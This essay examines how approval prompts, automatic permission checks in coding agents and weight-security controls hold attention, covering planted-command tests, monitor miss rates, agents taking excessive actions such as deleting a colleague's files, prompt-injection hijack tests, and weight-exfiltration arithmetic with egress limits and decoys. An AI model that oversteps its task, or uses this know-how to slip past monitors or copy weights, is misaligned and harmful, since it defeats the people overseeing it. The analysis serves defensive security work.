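Unlike a false alarm, an inserted threat rewards the screener for looking. But every threat she catches turns out to be artificial, so she may assume a real one is artificial too. Airports need a procedure that has screeners treat each threat as real until the system identifies it as artificial.

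If the software draws on a small library of images, screeners may also learn to recognize particular pictures, or the slightly unnatural way they sit in the bag. Their scores will then rise without their getting any better at finding real bombs. A high score shows at best that the screener can detect the kinds of threat in the library. Planted examples also have to be frequent enough to change what people expect if they are to restore attention through practice. One planted request a year could reveal a careless approver, but it would hardly change how often she expects to find a problem.

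### Pointing and calling

Japanese railways use a routine called *pointing and calling* to keep drivers attentive. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows, such as "signal clear," and does the same with her speed and the timetable. Station staff point along the platform before a train leaves, and many Japanese factories have adopted the practice.

Shigeru Haga and two colleagues tested pointing and calling at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute in a 1994 experiment published in 1996. Participants had to press the button that matched a colored light. They pressed the wrong one 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor spoke, 1.5% when they pointed, 1.0% when they named the color aloud, and 0.38% when they did both. Pointing and calling together thus reduced errors by about 84%.

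Pointing directs people's eyes to the right object, and naming its state makes it harder for them to act on what they only expect to see. Both also delay the response slightly, which leaves time to catch a slip. Some of the benefit may come from the delay alone, so a short pause might achieve part of the same result.

The experiment was a brief test of a simple task in which the light kept changing. A train driver may see hundreds of clear signals for every stop signal, and after some years she may make the gestures and calls while thinking about something else. The experiment could not measure this. It also measured wrong responses to a working light, not whether people would notice that the light had failed. Railways that use the method have many other safeguards, such as automatic train stops, so their accident records can't isolate its effect.

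### Visible actions that hold attention

Pointing and calling, typing a justification and ticking a surgical checklist are all visible, but people can complete some of them without paying attention. An office worker can type "to support a client project" without thinking about the software, and a surgical team can tick a box without checking the patient. A driver who has to name a signal's color must look at it, provided the color varies too much to guess safely. NIST applied a similar principle when it replaced the tap on a phone with a code that the user has to transfer from one device to the other.

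An AI lab could design its checks the same way. A researcher could try to open an outside connection from a sandbox and record the result, instead of just confirming that the sandbox is sealed. An approver could state which model a request concerns and what the requester will be able to do with it, without copying the answer from the form. Each step adds some friction, so it makes sense only where a person's judgment can change the outcome.

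Even a well-designed check will become a habit if the result never changes. If the outside connection fails every day, the researcher will soon write "failed" before the test has finished. Occasional planned exceptions would give her a reason to read the result. For example, someone could open the sandbox for a drill or plant a dangerous command among those a coding agent proposes.

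## Approval prompts in coding agents

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic planted one dangerous command among the approval prompts that each of 1,053 people saw in its coding agent, Claude Code. It also ran an automatic check on the same commands. Few studies test a salient control and an invisible one against the same dangers, so this is the closest thing to a head-to-head test.

### From prompts to an automatic check

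Before auto mode, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve every file change and every *shell command* (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder, installs a program or uploads a file). Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledged that users could not start a large task under these settings and leave it running unattended.

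In auto mode, a second AI model checks each riskier action against what the user has asked for and more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. The second model does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might give a persuasive but wrong reason for a dangerous step. When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the user may never notice the block.

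The check has a quick first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one blocked. Anthropic measured both stages in March.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic thus accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick stage alone would block about 850, enough that users would soon notice it, while the full check would block about 40.

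*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before the change. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One dangerous command each

A research firm recruited the testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

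People refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and the check blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were stopped only by the check and 6 only by the person. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

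Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 6 more than the check stopped alone, and it would have meant bringing back all the prompts.

People also refused only 5.2% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the check to detect, just as two nurses tend to miss the same drug errors.

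The figure of 943 is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with the check in place. They might read even less, since people tend to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. They might also read more, if the check sent them only the few cases it could not settle. The study did not test either arrangement.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain this decline, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason they approved so many, although they may have already had a habit of approving prompts.

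### Approvals and bypasses in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August report. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve commands without examining them, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The planted dangerous commands are better evidence, since people refused only 13.6% of them. If a careful reader would recognize 95% of clearly dangerous commands, that refusal rate means people examined only about 14% of the planted ones.

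Many users had also arranged not to see the prompts:

- 62% had used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The first two figures count anyone who has ever done this, even if the exemption covered only one harmless command. The third is more useful because it counts sessions, though some of them may have run inside a sandbox, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

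As a rough estimate, suppose that dangerous commands occur equally often in all sessions, that a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and that people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest. The approval system then stops about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%), and standing exemptions in the sessions with prompts would lower that figure.

Other researchers have found similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 48% said they read the requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything "kind of defeats the point of being faster." Carelessness may be more common than these answers suggest, because people seldom like to admit it.

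*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could hardly have judged. Some cases fall into both groups. These reports show how the damage happens, but they can't establish how often it happens because few people write a report when nothing goes wrong.

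Scrutiny also seems to decline when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which favors habituation over the alternative explanation that the agents' code improved during the seven months studied.

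This evidence fits the workaround claim, but none of the studies varied the number of prompts while keeping the work the same. The switch to auto mode offers a natural test. If people were using bypass mode to avoid interruptions, the share of sessions that start in it should have fallen well below 25% after August 2026. Anthropic's August report could give only the figure from before the switch.

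### Developers who know the danger

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The awareness claim might lead one to expect the opposite, with developers who know what agents can do wrong reading the prompts more closely.

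Hearing about an incident probably does not make people careless. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were only slightly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

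In a survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change) were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read passwords and other secrets. This is an association, so it may be that careful developers both inspect diffs and reject risky requests. But a diff also gives reviewers something concrete to examine, which many prompts do not.

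### Why people reject plans but not commands

Before starting work, Claude Code can also present a plan of the steps it intends to take. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of ordinary permission requests. The same people can evidently say no, so it matters how plans differ from permission requests.

The two rates measure different things. A user who rejects a plan usually wants the work done another way and has not caught a danger. To compare vigilance, an experimenter would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan. Still, a user has to read at least some of a plan to disagree with it.

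Plans may get more attention because they are rarer, but fewer prompts did not make people more careful in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 60% of the excessive ones. A second group received only 10 prompts, including all 7 for excessive actions, and blocked 54%, even though a much higher share of their prompts deserved refusal. But the session took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

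The evidence for the effect of an approval prompt's content is stronger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent. In every group, half the requests were unsafe, so the groups differed only in the prompt they saw.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
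|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most detailed prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half. The difference between the prompt with the log and the one with the statement of the effect could be due to chance, so most of the reduction should be attributed to the added information. With 20 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. People who find that half of all requests are unsafe will also be more alert than a developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand.

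Better prompts take longer to read. The most detailed one added 17 seconds to each decision, or about 28 minutes a day for a developer who gets 100 prompts. Few developers would accept that delay for routine commands, but it would be well worth it for the few decisions that matter.

The stakes also seem to affect how people respond to prompts. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Neither action was part of the task, and both appeared in the same kind of prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

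However, a developer has to read a prompt to learn that it asks to delete something. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous, presumably because the prompts looked like all the others. A plan looks different from these prompts even before anyone reads it. A bad plan also wastes hours of work, whereas a carelessly approved command usually does no harm.

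Content is the best supported of these explanations, because Hossain and colleagues held the frequency of prompts constant. Rarity is still plausible, but nobody has tested it over long sessions, where it would matter most.

### How far Anthropic's comparison holds

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the automatic check, and wrote the report that justified making it the default. It also helped decide which commands counted as dangerous. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a different set of commands could have changed the gap.

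The test environment probably made people look less careful than they are. A tester may be sensible to approve a destructive command on a machine that holds nothing of value, whereas developers working on their own projects have something to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, and the study can't show which effect was larger. Even if people caught dangerous commands at four times the rate in their own work, they would catch 54% of them, still far below the check's 89%.

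Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. For example, one engineer at the payroll software company Gusto normally uses auto mode but approves each step by hand when he works on live systems, according to Vorwerck. If many people do this, the manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

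The flags could also distort the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 sessions in each mode end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions but 2,500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise flags, the harm rates among flagged sessions will be 6% and 2.4%. A fair comparison would use all sessions and assign the mode at random.

The 17% miss rate from March does not conflict with the 11% from August, because the March figure came from only 52 real cases and is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. Those cases were all actions that an Anthropic employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and the check might do better or worse on those.

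In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." In August it again recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The advice is consistent with the experiment, which tested typical reviewers, not careful ones. But it relies on people reading closely when it matters, and most testers did not read closely enough to stop a clearly dangerous command. An engineer who deliberately leaves auto mode for one risky task will see fewer prompts that day. The choice and the fewer prompts may make him more careful, much as nurses did better with second checks they had chosen to request.

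### Independent tests of the check

Outside firms have tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. One tried to hijack agents by putting malicious instructions in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with both the check and the prompts off. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about how well the check works.

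The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He also points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation. No other group seems to have repeated the planted-command experiment with developers, but academic researchers have tested the check itself and found much higher miss rates.

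Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the task's limits. Among the actions that auto mode's check evaluated, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the limits and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's figures to the kind of task and do not regard it as a contradiction.

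A later study suggests why the check does so badly on such tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checks in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

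The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and ran the checks again on the same actions.

| Coding agent | Excessive actions missed, original request | Excessive actions missed, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions once the limits were clear. A stronger AI model did not reliably help. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 attempts. The Claude Code figures come from only 24 actions, and the added sentences matched the researchers' scoring rules exactly, so ordinary users would probably see smaller gains.

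This is a good argument for involving people, because the user knows whose files she meant and no background check can determine that from an ambiguous request. But she doesn't need to answer dozens of prompts to supply that information. She could write one sentence at the start, a salient step that adds little friction.

Broad rules seem to work less well than specific limits. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the moment they were most likely to say yes. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. This group blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% among people who had set no rules.

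### Planted tests

The planted command is probably the most useful part of Anthropic's study for other labs, which could test almost any approval step the same way:

1. Write a request that a careful reviewer should refuse, and make sure that approving it does nothing.
2. Insert it among real requests at a random moment, in the usual format.
3. Record whether the reviewer refuses it, and tell the reviewer afterward.
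4. Run any automatic check on the same request, so that a two-by-two table can show what each one adds.

The lab should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests. Without them, a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Too many tests would make reviewers look harder than usual and spoil the measurement.

Planted requests can also reveal when a background check has failed silently. The check's ordinary blocks are a rougher signal. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. If that rate is typical and sessions are independent, 50 sessions in a row would have no blocks only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so a long run without blocks would be a good reason to investigate.

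Small labs will struggle to measure small improvements. Suppose that a lab wants to know whether a new design reduces the share of planted requests that people bypass from 10% to 5%. It assigns half its staff to each design and tests everyone once. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (*5% significance*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (*80% power*). The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

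*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The lab would need about 860 people in total. With only 100 in each group, it would have about a 27% chance of detecting the improvement, and would probably conclude that a design that halves bypasses makes no difference.

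Studies can detect large effects with much smaller samples. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% takes only about 55 people per group, and a handful of people would be enough for a gap as large as 13.6% versus 89%.

A lab can also test each person several times, but four tests of one person give less information than one test each of four people, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless each time. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, testing each person four times would reduce the number of people needed per group from 430 to about 205. The lab would also have to space the tests far enough apart that reviewers don't start looking for them.

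## Access to model weights

A lab can't recall model weights once someone has copied them. Labs therefore have more reason to accept friction when protecting weights than in everyday coding, where a developer can often restore a folder that an agent deletes. They also use several controls at once, including some that researchers notice every day and others that they may never notice.

### Which controls researchers notice

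Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The table sorts the main ones by when a researcher would notice them.

| Control | When a researcher would notice it |
|---|---|
| Two-party control over the weights | Whenever she asks for access |
| Physical security keys and sessions that time out | Whenever she logs in |
| Extra review of changes to sensitive code | When she changes that code |
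| Software allowlist, which lets only approved programs run | When she tries a program that isn't on the list |
| Egress limits | When she moves a lot of data out of the protected environment |
| Activity logs, automatic alerts and decoys | Normally never |

The allowlist affects some researchers much more than others. Someone who uses the same few tools every day may not know it exists, while a colleague who likes to try new open-source programs will keep being blocked. She could run them on a personal laptop instead, just as office workers used their phones to open blocked websites.

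Anthropic tried to limit the friction of code review by having Claude help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It said its new rules for code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no measurements.

### What the second person adds

Anthropic gives two main reasons for two-party control. An attacker who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights with that account alone, and a colleague reviews each request. Because permissions expire, the security team also has fewer active ones to monitor.

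All this assumes the colleague would refuse a bad request. The hospital studies give reason to doubt that, since a second nurse's check did not clearly reduce errors when the first nurse had shared her answer. An approver who reads only the requester's typed justification is in a similar position to the second nurse. But the approver may know things an attacker doesn't, such as that the requester is on vacation.

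Some dangerous requests also look harmless on their own. RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, gives the example of code that reads a single weight. Anyone who can run that code often enough can extract the whole model. An approver who judges one request at a time would probably miss this, but a running total of the data leaving the system could reveal it.

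RAND also recommends that two people approve any change to sensitive code, and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this rule. A "force submit" button or a way to open the files directly would defeat it. Labs need to check for such bypasses, especially when the rule looks strong on paper.

### How long a theft would take

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of the weights. If a model takes up *S* bytes and data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying it out takes

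*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds

because a byte is 8 bits. For a hypothetical model of 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes), a limit of 1 gigabit per second gives 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A limit of 10 megabits per second, 100 times lower, gives about 18.5 days.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Labs often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink this model to 500 gigabytes. Part of a model might also be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises labs to set their limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size.

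| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full model (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| A 4-bit version (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A tenth of the original size (200 gigabytes) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

With RAND's safety margin, even the lower limit would delay a theft by less than two days. A theft that began on Friday evening could be over before anyone returned to work on Monday, so the limit helps only if an alarm goes off and someone responds over the weekend. A patient thief could also stay well below the limit to avoid attention. At a tenth of the lower limit, copying the full model would take about six months.

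Few researchers would notice the higher limit, which would mainly delay people who move whole models between data centers. At the lower limit, a one-megabyte chart would still leave in under a second, but a gigabyte of test transcripts would take 13 minutes.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, would have the most trouble with the export limits. Suppose one of them records 10,000 numbers from inside the model for each of 10 million word fragments, at 2 bytes per number. The resulting 200 gigabytes would take 27 minutes to export at the higher limit and 44 hours at the lower one. If she can analyze the data inside the protected environment and export only the results, she won't notice either limit.

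A shared bandwidth limit can become noticeable even if no one moves much data. If 100 researchers each export one gigabyte a day, the transfers take about 22 hours at 10 megabits per second. Much more growth would create a queue, and researchers would start asking for exemptions.

RAND's own suggestion is far stricter. It would let approved researchers run any code on the weights, but cap the total output at, for example, 1% of the model's size per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, an average of about 5 kilobits per second. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher. Two researchers who used their full quotas would exceed the 1% cap, so a lab could not adopt both figures for a model of this size.

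One person with that quota would need almost 17 years to remove 200 gigabytes. But if a lab gave quotas to 50 accounts, as in RAND's example, an attacker who controlled all of them could do it in four months. A quota also makes the egress limit salient, because researchers have to track how much they have left.

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Both groups could be right about different labs. The harm to legitimate work depends largely on how much analysis researchers can do without exporting data, and a lab can increase that amount by building better tools inside the protected environment.

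### How an invisible limit can reduce interruptions

The egress limit also affects how often a lab needs to interrupt researchers. Suppose 30 researchers each work with the weights for 40 hours a week, and an attacker hijacks one approved session and keeps control of it until the permission expires.

| Length of each permission | Requests per week | Data stolen at 1 gigabit per second | Data stolen at 10 megabits per second |
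|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 450 gigabytes | 4.5 gigabytes |
| 8 hours | 150 | The full model | 36 gigabytes |

If each approval takes two minutes, the one-hour permissions would take 40 hours of approvers' time a week, and the eight-hour permissions would take 5. With the one-hour permissions, approvers would also handle eight times as many requests, which gives them more opportunity to start clicking "authorize" out of habit.

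With the lower egress limit, the eight-hour permission exposes 36 gigabytes, while the one-hour permission with the higher limit exposes 450. The lab in this example would do better to tighten the invisible egress limit and ask for approval less often. This holds only while the limit works, and a silent failure would harm this lab more than a lab that relied on frequent approvals.

To find such failures, RAND proposes that at its higher security levels, software inside the protected environment should continually try to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. If it succeeded, the lab would know that the isolation had failed. A separate team would also look for routes that the software would miss. These tests would check an invisible control in the way that planted requests check an approver, and they wouldn't interrupt anyone.

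### OpenAI's compartments

A lab can also limit how many people know about a project. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting," which divides work into compartments. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for the model later called o1 could discuss it in shared office spaces. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the compartments separated code and data as well as conversations.

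The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* explains that OpenAI also adopted a deny-by-default network rule to keep weights from leaking. Internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection, so the rule is invisible to anyone whose work doesn't need one. The compartments, by contrast, are among the most salient controls a lab can have, because employees have to think about them whenever they talk to a colleague.

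Some employees found the compartments almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. One anonymous remark can't show how common the problem was, but the design flaw it describes is plausible. OpenAI has since refined the approach, according to McKay.

If a project has 20 datasets and a researcher needs three, an all-or-nothing rule either gives her all 20, exposing 17 she doesn't need, or gives her none. If she gets none, she will probably ask a cleared colleague to send her the three, as office workers borrowed logins while waiting for their own. Finer permissions would remove the reason for that workaround, but someone would have to decide on each one and keep the list up to date.

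AI tools can also undermine compartments by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase might show a researcher material she isn't cleared to see. Neither she nor the person who set up the assistant would necessarily realize this was a breach.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic explained that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's use of AI agents had outgrown traditional access controls.

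Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but did not say how many accounts lost access. People with standing access don't have to ask each time, so employees who lost it but still need the systems presumably have to make more requests. Removing an automated program's access doesn't interrupt anyone unless the program stops working.

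It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This goes further than a limit on egress speed. A researcher who never moves large files would not notice that limit, but the block may stop her from downloading a small program from an outside site. Every permitted destination is a possible way out, so the lab has to review the list of exceptions as well as the rule.

The effort visibly disrupted other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Its product teams paused most new features. Teams could return to their earlier work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer.

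### Protection against states

In its 2025 standard, Anthropic did not promise to stop states that specifically target the company. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, had already described what stopping such states might take. It defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Something researchers would notice |
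|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity for sensitive accounts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Using a physical key again if more than about a minute has passed since the last time |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, except in an isolated room |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access |
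| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production, and supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but less on the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

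RAND also advised labs to enforce rules through software wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow them. Its example is the millions of emails that people have mistakenly sent to addresses ending in ".ml" (Mali) instead of ".mil" (the US military). A filter could block the wrong ending without relying on a reminder to work every time someone types an address.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, published a similar scale for algorithmic insights, the research methods that make models better. The first two levels impose little burden, and the third imposes noticeable constraints. At the fourth, a lab would restrict remote work to approved locations, require employees to report certain relationships, and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. At the fifth, it would end remote work on these methods, bar anyone from working in more than one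 of the most sensitive compartments, and possibly house some staff on site.

That last rule is particularly awkward for research, because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A researcher who can see only one compartment can't notice that a method from another would solve her problem.

### The cost to research

Critics worry that state-level protection would slow research greatly. Researchers would have to wait for approvals, talk to fewer colleagues, and give up some experiments. They might also be unable to use the newest models as assistants. Safety research could suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of testing the strongest available model in many ways.

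Waiting for approval slows researchers more when their experiments are short. Suppose each experiment requires an hour's wait. A researcher whose experiments take two hours could run four in an eight-hour day without the wait, but would average fewer than three with it. A colleague whose training run takes three days would lose only about 1% of her time. The first researcher could reduce the loss by requesting approval for several experiments at once, but not if each depends on the result of the one before.

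RAND found that many existing interpretability workflows, including those that use popular software for studying and debugging models, give researchers full access to the weights and so would break its rules from level 3 upward.

RAND proposes giving researchers narrower ways to use the weights. For example, one function would let them send data through the model and get back only the output of its final layer, and another would let them train the model without reading its weights. This would suit researchers whose methods fit those functions, but people who need to look inside the model in ways nobody planned for would still need the isolated room or a quota.

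Another reply is that slower research is acceptable if theft could cause extreme harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it was a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the burden at a particular lab. The answer may therefore also vary within a lab, with the strictest rules covering one dangerous model and ordinary rules covering the rest.

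These estimates come from expert judgment, and the experts were mostly security specialists. Of the 20 participants in the May 2025 workshop behind the insights report, one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Researchers might have predicted larger losses, or thought of less disruptive ways to work under the same rules. A lab could get better evidence by moving one team to a stricter environment and comparing its output with that of a similar team.

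The choice is harder because a lab that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its rivals. A law could require the same of every developer of high-risk models, though a national law would not bind foreign rivals. Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared four approaches in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) and judged that government-enforced standards would provide the most security but place the heaviest burden on companies.

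### Open monitoring and hidden decoys

Monitoring can deter a thief only if she knows about it. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies, using scenarios in which someone misused a computer system. People who were more aware of their employer's security policies, training and monitoring expected more certain or more severe punishment. A lower intention to misuse the system was associated more with the expected severity of punishment than with its certainty.

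This supports telling researchers that the lab monitors access to the weights. But the study measured what people said they would do, and most scenarios that tempt an office worker are far less serious than stealing a frontier model. The risk of punishment may not deter a spy whose government has promised to protect her, or an employee whose family has been threatened. An outsider using a stolen account may never have seen the warning.

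RAND recommends deterring disloyal employees by telling staff that the lab monitors their use of the weights. It also cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Colleagues can report such behavior only if they know what to look for. However, the figure covers only thieves who were caught, and doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way.

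A *honeypot*, or decoy, depends on secrecy. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so its alerts should rarely be false alarms, unlike the drug alerts and browser warnings that people learned to dismiss.

If a thief finds *r* real copies and *d* decoys and can't tell them apart, the chance that the first one she opens is a decoy is

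*d* / (*r* + *d*)

With three real copies and seven decoys, that chance is 70%. It falls to zero for a researcher who uses the real weights every day and knows where they are. Decoys are therefore better at catching outsiders and employees without access than at catching the trusted insiders whom Anthropic's 2025 standard left out of scope. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective in general.

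A lab can combine deterrence with secrecy by telling everyone that it logs access to the weights and uses decoys, without revealing where the decoys are or what triggers an alert. The announcement might deter a hesitant thief, and keeping the details secret would still help the lab catch a determined one. Announcing the exact threshold for an egress alarm would be a mistake, since a thief could then stay just below it.

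The announcement should also be true. If researchers believe the lab monitors everything, they may stop reporting what they see, like the office employees who assumed someone would catch an unsafe download. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

### Counts of bypasses and exceptions

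In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised to reduce exceptions and bypasses and to develop better metrics for making sure that exceptions end on time. Neither that report nor the company's August 2026 update gives the number of exceptions or bypasses, so outsiders can't tell from these documents how often researchers bypass the weight controls.

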